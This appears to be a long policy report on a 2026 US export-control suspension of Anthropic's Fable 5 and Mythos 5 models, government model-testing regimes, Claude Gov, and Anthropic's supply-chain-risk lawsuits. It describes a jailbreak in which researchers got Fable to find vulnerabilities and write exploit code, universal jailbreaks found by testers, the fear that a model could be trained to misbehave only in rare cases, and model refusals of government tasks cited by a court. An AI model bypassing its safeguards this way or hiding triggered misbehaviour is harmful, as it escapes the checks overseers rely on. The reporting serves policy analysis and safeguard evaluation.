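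Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which relies on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model from its answers, giving it access may be almost as good as giving it the technology. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the regulations treat a similar case differently. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

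The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology, for instance if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help develop.

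The order has a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who handles the weights has access to the model itself, and that access is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard essay. If that is right, Commerce may have had authority to restrict some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not a foreign customer in the United States.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on that question, so it may stay open until Commerce sends a similar letter. Mayer Brown warns that, under a broad reading of the original letter, any company that sells AI-based cloud products to foreigners could need a licence.

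### Why Americans lost access too

Ordinary accounts do not record nationality, so the order on foreign nationals also stopped Americans from using Fable. Location is a poor substitute for nationality. A French engineer working in Boston appears to be an American user, but counts as a foreign person under the export rules unless they have US citizenship or permanent residence. An American working in Paris may also have been covered, since the licence requirement applied to any destination abroad.

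Checking every account holder's passport would not have kept foreign nationals from using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from other companies' software. An American bank's program, for example, might send a document to Fable and show the summary to whichever analyst is on duty. That analyst may not be American, and Anthropic does not know who it is. To comply, the bank would have to find every tool that uses the model and control which employees have access.

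Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic had vetted their organisations, but the company still could not separate foreign employees from the rest on a few hours' notice. The second letter avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can trace by serial number. The objection holds for downloadable software, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers. Anthropic closed it within hours, though it could not let only the permitted users through. If the government wants to apply a nationality rule to a hosted model without cutting everyone off, the developer will need much more information about its users in advance, such as the information OpenAI and Anthropic collect for their security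 programmes.

### What the jailbreak showed

The government has published no technical account of its concern, so its position is known mostly through unnamed officials. They told Axios that Amazon had reached some Mythos capabilities that posed a national security threat, and that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible but released Fable anyway. One source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

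Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could release hardly any new models, since no company can yet make one that resists all jailbreaks.

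Anthropic had tested the claim by the end of the month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

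These tests came from the company under investigation, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help, which Anthropic could not remove without making the model worse at fixing software. Axios reported that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but that does not address her technical argument. A stronger reason for caution is that Anthropic chose her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

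Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. The signatories included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do the same thing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the number of signatories grew from just over 40 on Sunday evening to nearly 150 by Tuesday. According to Defense One (2026), the signatories also recommended that regulators consult industry and academia, make new AI policy through a democratic process, and give companies time to fix problems.

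The number of signatures is good evidence of how defenders felt about losing the model, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris's colleagues signed without having read Amazon's report. Stamos had better information than most because he had spoken to technical staff on the companies' side of the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said officials appeared to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a *proof of concept*, code that demonstrates a vulnerability. Attackers can use such code as a blueprint, and defenders use it to understand the flaw. He said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks that run without human help, and that Fable couldn't take the whole Linux kernel and return a list of its security bugs.

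The available evidence favours Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak could do, but officials had a better argument about what it might lead to. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a jailbreak that removed all of Fable's safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, it didn't matter much that GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's results, because even a complete jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would give the public a less capable model.

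In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that if officials believed foreigners might gain a dangerous capability, it was prudent to stop access at once and judge the technical merits later. The strength of that argument depends on how likely a universal jailbreak was, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding one. Nobody had found one by 30 June either, although Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. A narrow bypass two days after launch was some reason to look harder, but weak evidence that a universal jailbreak was close.

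The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos users already had the capabilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, so they had little need for a jailbreak. The earlier dispute over the telecom company is a more plausible reason, since it concerned which foreign organisations could use Mythos at all. The sequence in which the models returned fits this explanation. Mythos 5 came back first, to American organisations, and Fable returned only after a technical fix.

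For that fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a kind of problem Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old ones were that strong, it is harder to see why Commerce needed to take Fable off the market for 18 days to improve them.

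Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would get a low score for added capability. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging whether the finding was serious enough to justify a recall.

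### What Anthropic agreed to, and what is still secret

Lutnick lifted the controls conditionally. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports from his letter that Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, to work with the government on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treats the settlement as ending only the immediate crisis.

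In its own published list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the voluntary preview in the June executive order, which Anthropic said it had helped the government develop. But Anthropic made these promises after the government had shown that it could take a product off the market within hours, and Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them.

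Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's first letter and published it on 16 June, making its wording and legal grounds public. But Commerce has not explained which military intelligence use it feared, why it considered every foreign person a risk, or why it singled out Anthropic. Just Security notes that some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. A White House official told Axios that the two matters were unrelated.

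The organisations approved on 26 June were listed in an annex, and Anthropic did not name them when it announced that their access had been restored. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the approval followed work on "undisclosed risks" with Mythos. If these risks were different from the jailbreak, outsiders have been arguing about only part of the government's case. The government could have published its criteria for approving organisations, even though it may well have had intelligence it could not publish.

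The decision also got less scrutiny inside the government than its scale might suggest. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

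### How allies lost access and got it back

The order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital fell under the same licence requirement as a customer in Moscow. Before 12 June, anyone in a country where Anthropic sold its services could buy Fable, and a smaller group of foreign organisations, reportedly including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos through Glasswing. The UK government's AI Security Institute also had early access to Fable and tested its safeguards before the launch.

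All foreign customers lost the two new models that Friday. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so they may have kept the older Mythos Preview, but Axios describes Preview as having been available to Glasswing members "before Friday". Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. Even after Lutnick had lifted the controls on both models, though, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners.

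During the partial return, an organisation's nationality mattered more than its employees'. A German engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but a German power company could not. This makes some sense as security policy, because an American employer has to obey American law and can control its own staff. But it does little to secure software that both American and German utilities use, which either might need to repair.

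European leaders met President Trump, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, while the order was still in force. President Macron met Amodei separately. RUSI had expected the leaders to discuss the suspension, but it reports that they did not do so in the meeting with Trump, which ended without firm results. The companies spoke about collaboration and regulation, and news emerged that Anthropic and the White House were working on a way to rate the severity of flaws. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The allied governments had no formal role in the negotiations that would decide when their hospitals, banks and agencies got the models back.

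The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American executive order. But a company subject to the Office's powers can also be subject to an American order. If the Office had asked to test Fable in mid-June, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to comply. RUSI adds that even in normal times, developers are reluctant to let the Office test their models because it is also their regulator.

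### The turn to domestic and open-weight models

A country that depends on a model hosted by an American company can lose access to it overnight. Governments had worried about this before June, and the order gave them an example. RUSI argues that the order strengthened the push for *AI sovereignty*, which means having models and computing infrastructure that another country cannot switch off. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, which includes an open-source software strategy and a proposed law to build up cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK were planning what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model.

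These plans had other causes as well, and large industrial projects take longer to prepare than the few days between the order and RUSI's commentary. Projects outside Europe also began for other reasons. Chile announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February. South-East Asia has SEA-LION, India has Sarvam, and the Gulf states have Falcon and ALLaM. The order may bring such projects more money and political support.

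A domestic model can also be sovereign but not good enough. None of these projects offers a tool for finding software flaws to match the one Glasswing members lost in June, which was one of the best in the world. Building an equivalent would require computing power, data and specialists that few countries have. RUSI itself doubts that "full independence" is achievable.

Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper, and a government that runs one on its own hardware can keep using it whatever Washington decides. Stamos argued that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable in analysing security flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 reproduced everything in Amazon's report, which supports his claim for at least one task. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national programme builds on them. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers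 in Africa and Latin America.

American officials issued the order partly to keep a powerful capability from Chinese intelligence. It would work against that aim if allies stopped trusting American suppliers and came to rely on Chinese models. The size of this effect is uncertain. Eighteen days without Fable was a short interruption, and most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A defence ministry planning for the next ten years is likely to take the interruption more seriously than an ordinary business.

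To reassure European customers, Microsoft had earlier promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic publicly disagreed with Lutnick's order but complied that night, and one of its customers filed the lawsuit. A promise to sue offers limited protection in such a case because the service stays off unless a judge quickly suspends the order.

### Can a foreign government be a trusted partner?

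The executive order sets no nationality requirement for trusted partners, and the framework that might contain one is still unpublished. No published rule therefore allows a foreign government to claim the status or excludes it. The only approved list known from June is the annex for Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, consisted of US organisations.

In practice, foreign governments get access through the developers, as several European cyber agencies have done with OpenAI. A foreign agency that wants Specialized Access from Anthropic must satisfy both the company and the US government. OpenAI approves its applicants itself, but the order to Anthropic showed that the US government can interrupt access a developer has already granted.

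## Governments as testers and as military customers

Governments also get access to frontier models as testers and as customers, and the US government is both. Neither role depends on trusted-partner status. As testers, governments examine a model, often before its release and without its safeguards, to learn how dangerous it is. As customers, they buy versions that permit more uses than the commercial ones for their own work, including intelligence and war.

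### Testing by agreement

In the United States the main government tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that examined GPT-5.6 before its general release. It has agreements with five developers. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

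The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do research with their developers. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses a request, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked on that request. Without the safeguards, the tester can see what a criminal could do with the model after finding a jailbreak, or a foreign state after stealing it.

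Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. These agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members in 2024 included the Defense Department and the NSA. CAISI needs these evaluators because judging whether a model could help build a weapon takes specialist and often secret knowledge. But some of them work for agencies that carry out cyberattacks as well as defend against them, and in its announcement NIST mentions no limit on how they may use what they learn.

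Britain's AI Security Institute also gets models by agreement. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the American centre in late 2024, and it had early access to Fable 5 in 2026. In a December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, although some took its experts far longer to break than others. Such findings help outsiders judge how much to rely on safeguards, but CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

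Neither body can block a release or require a developer to hand over a model. But an American developer that stopped cooperating would run much the same risks as one that refused the voluntary preview under the June executive order.

### The European Union's legal powers

The European Commission can compel developers to give it access to general-purpose models. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand technical documentation and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model.

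The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists could prompt this. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
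|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreements with five developers | Agreements with developers | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| When it tests | Before and after release | Before and after release | Mainly after release |
| What it gets | The model, often with few or no safeguards | The model, including its safeguards | Documents, information and access to the model |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
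| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

European officials are likely to see a model later than American or British officials do, even though the EU has a law requiring access and the US does not. The EU AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the EU market, and it does not require developers to submit models for government testing before release. If a developer offers its strongest model only to American partners, it may not have to give the AI Office any access to that model.

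### What government versions allow

Some government versions differ from commercial ones mainly in where they run. In January 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov for US agencies. An agency can run it in its own Microsoft cloud environment, including the cloud Microsoft reserves for government, and so manage its own security and data. Its features are much the same as those of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies.

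Anthropic's Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025, also changes what users may do. The most detailed public description is in Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Claude Gov keeps only some of the commercial model's safeguards. Its monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

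The usage policy for Pentagon work is also looser. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, which OpenAI's government terms for its Daybreak programme forbid, as well as analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

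An agency might want a special version because the ordinary commercial model can refuse some of its prompts. This happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access to suit its mission.

Claude Gov runs on classified systems, where Anthropic loses most of the controls it has over a hosted model. Once Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The two prohibitions in the usage policy were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

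Classified work also requires the government to vet the supplier. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic and three other American AI companies each won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. These companies did not include Anthropic, which had claimed in 2024 to be the first company with frontier models on classified government networks.

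### The two limits Anthropic kept

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

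Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people but lack the staff to read them. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person.

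The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and the elected government should decide how the military operates. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses.

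Anthropic denied that it wanted to make military decisions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. Even so, the Pentagon had a practical reason to object, because an officer cannot wait during an operation for a supplier to interpret its contract.

Anthropic's two limits also deserve separate treatment. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough to be used to kill people, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. It could still refuse to sell its product for surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

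Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

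Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering other customers' e-mails.

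More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. The company told the court that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won one challenge and lost the other.

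| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
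| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic showed that it could not access a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

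A model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances might pass the Pentagon's tests, so that fear had some basis. But it applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference was that officials distrusted Anthropic, and they based that distrust heavily on its criticism of the Pentagon in the press.

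The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company was not the kind of saboteur section 3252 describes, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott by contractors. The official justification, a four-page memorandum by Michael, was dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March Michael e-mailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which the judge thought hard to reconcile with his memorandum's reference to an "unacceptable national security threat". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

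The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend the second designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September.

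The majority relied on the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because it embeds restrictions that stop Claude from performing certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion.

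By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to push updates sufficient grounds for the designation. The court also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

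This reading could affect many companies besides Anthropic, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A future defence secretary could use the same argument to exclude a company whose model refused a military task, whatever the company's reasons. The secretary would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points, so these conditions may not restrain a future secretary much.

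The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because the two laws define the risk differently. That difference explains why the courts read the statutes differently, but it does less to explain their disagreement over the Constitution. The California court found violations of free speech and due process, while the Washington court rejected both claims against the parallel designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

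Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the September ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Defense Department work, but it does not stop other agencies from using Claude or contractors from using it for unrelated business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that sided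 with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. The company briefed senior officials on Mythos before announcing Project Glasswing and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, started to deploy Mythos in April, weeks after Hegseth's designation.

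### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat was to force Anthropic to supply Claude. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, most of which lapse unless Congress renews them. The main one is the power to place *priority-rated orders*. A company that receives such an order must generally accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, even if that delays their deliveries. The government still pays for the order.

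Commerce Department rules set two ratings for orders. DX orders, for programmes of the highest urgency, take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them for routine supplies.

The government could fairly easily use the Act to obtain computing capacity, because cloud companies already sell computing time as a standard service and the Act covers services as well as goods. Suppose a cloud company has promised its last free cluster of AI chips to a bank for March, and the army then places a rated order for it. The army would get the cluster and the bank would have to wait. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities directly, although the Act sets extra conditions for controlling the distribution of materials in the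 civilian market.

A rated order for a model the developer already sells would put the government first in the queue when capacity was short, much as the priority telephone service does for emergency calls.

Hegseth wanted Claude on different terms, and those are harder to get with a rated order. A supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could reply that the terms were negotiable, since Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the Pentagon. It could also argue that a supplier should not be able to defeat a rated order by restricting what the military does with its product.

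Removing the two contractual limits would not in itself have required a new model, but Claude might still have refused some tasks because of its training, and Anthropic would have had to retrain it to change that. Forcing the company to build a new product would stretch a power meant for giving government orders priority.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on a different part of the Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. The order required developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. It did not give the government use of the models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

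Hegseth's threat in February 2026 is the only publicly known attempt to use the Act to obtain a frontier model on the government's terms. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week in favour of the supply-chain designation.

Judge Lin saw the threat as evidence against the designation, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since an army can need a product from a supplier it distrusts. But if Hegseth really feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military would have made little sense as a precaution. His directive of 27 February had the same weakness, because it required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

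## How the channels coexist with commercial sales

Most users of these channels are also ordinary customers. A bank with Daybreak access may buy ChatGPT for the rest of its staff. The Pentagon used its own version of Claude while companies bought the commercial version. The table applies the five questions from the first section to the main cases.

| Case | Who selects the users? | By what criteria? | What do users get? | What can a refused applicant do? | Is a public version on sale too? |
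|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October) | Anthropic, later with the US government | Importance of the organisation's software | Mythos models with fewer safeguards | Wait, or buy from a security vendor | From 9 June, with a break |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Published proofs of identity and security work | Fewer blocks; Mythos since October | Reapply after seven days | Yes |
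| Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity checks for individuals, a review for companies | Fewer refusals; specialised models in Red | Use the standard model; no known appeal | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI proposed names, officials gave feedback | Unpublished | The model 13 days early | Wait | Not until 9 July |
| Commerce order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | Nationality, then an unpublished list of US organisations | Mythos 5 before anyone else got it back | Wait or sue | Not from 12 June to 1 July |
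| CAISI testing | Developers and the government, by agreement | A public mission | Unreleased models, often with few safeguards | Not open to applicants | Usually later |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic and government customers, by contract | Public office | Looser rules and use on classified systems | Buy the commercial version | Yes |

Price does not determine who gets access through any of these channels. Ordinary customers were temporarily unable to buy any version of the model in three cases: Glasswing until June, the GPT-5.6 preview, and the Commerce order. The accredited channels have always operated alongside a public version of the model.

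### Delay, safeguards, separate products and interruption

A developer can delay general sale while selected users get access first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and put Fable 5, its first public model of the same class, on sale 63 days later. Many launch partners had used Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 63 days. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and people who wanted its security capabilities waited much longer than people who wanted a good general model.

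| What customers waited for | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model of the Mythos class | 7 April | 9 June | 63 days |
| Mythos scans inside Claude Security | 7 April | 21 August | 136 days |
| A way for security professionals in general to apply for Mythos | 7 April | 6 October | 182 days |
| General sale of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Return of Mythos 5 to approved US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 13 full days |
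| Return of Fable 5 to everyone | 12 June | 1 July | 18 full days |

A developer can avoid most of the delay by selling the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, the day Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Ordinary customers lose little under this arrangement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average. But professionals who test systems for weaknesses may trigger the safeguards constantly, and they still have to wait for Anthropic to admit them to a verification programme after the public version goes on sale.

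Approved users may get a separate product, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber or the Pentagon's Claude Gov. A developer can also build the restricted model into a product with a narrower purpose. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it offered organisations outside the programme Claude Security, which then ran on its latest public models. In August, Anthropic switched Claude Security to Mythos 5, which improved the scans, but customers could not use Mythos for anything else. For help repairing a flaw that Mythos found, customers have to use the models their organisation already has in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

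The Commerce order is the only case in which the government interrupted sales already under way. An interruption can do more harm than a delay because customers may have built the model into their work. Fable's customers had only three days to do so. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would cause much more disruption, even if it lasted no longer.

### Who pays for special access

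Anthropic's commitment of up to $100 million in credits was generous to the first Glasswing partners. Split equally among the roughly 50 original organisations, the full amount would be about $2 million each. At the participant price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, $100 million would buy 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens.

Anthropic provides the credits as computing time rather than cash, so the commitment probably cost it less than $100 million. Anthropic does not publish its cost of producing a token. In June it priced Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, 60% less than it charged for Mythos Preview in April. Either the April price was well above cost or the newer model was much cheaper to run. Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, describes the June price as roughly double that of Anthropic's other public models, so the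 April price was about five times theirs.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders in September is harder to assess, because it combines subsidised access with training and support. Subsidies in both companies' programmes also help win customers, because a security team that has spent months fitting its tools to one developer's model has a reason to keep using it after the credits run out.

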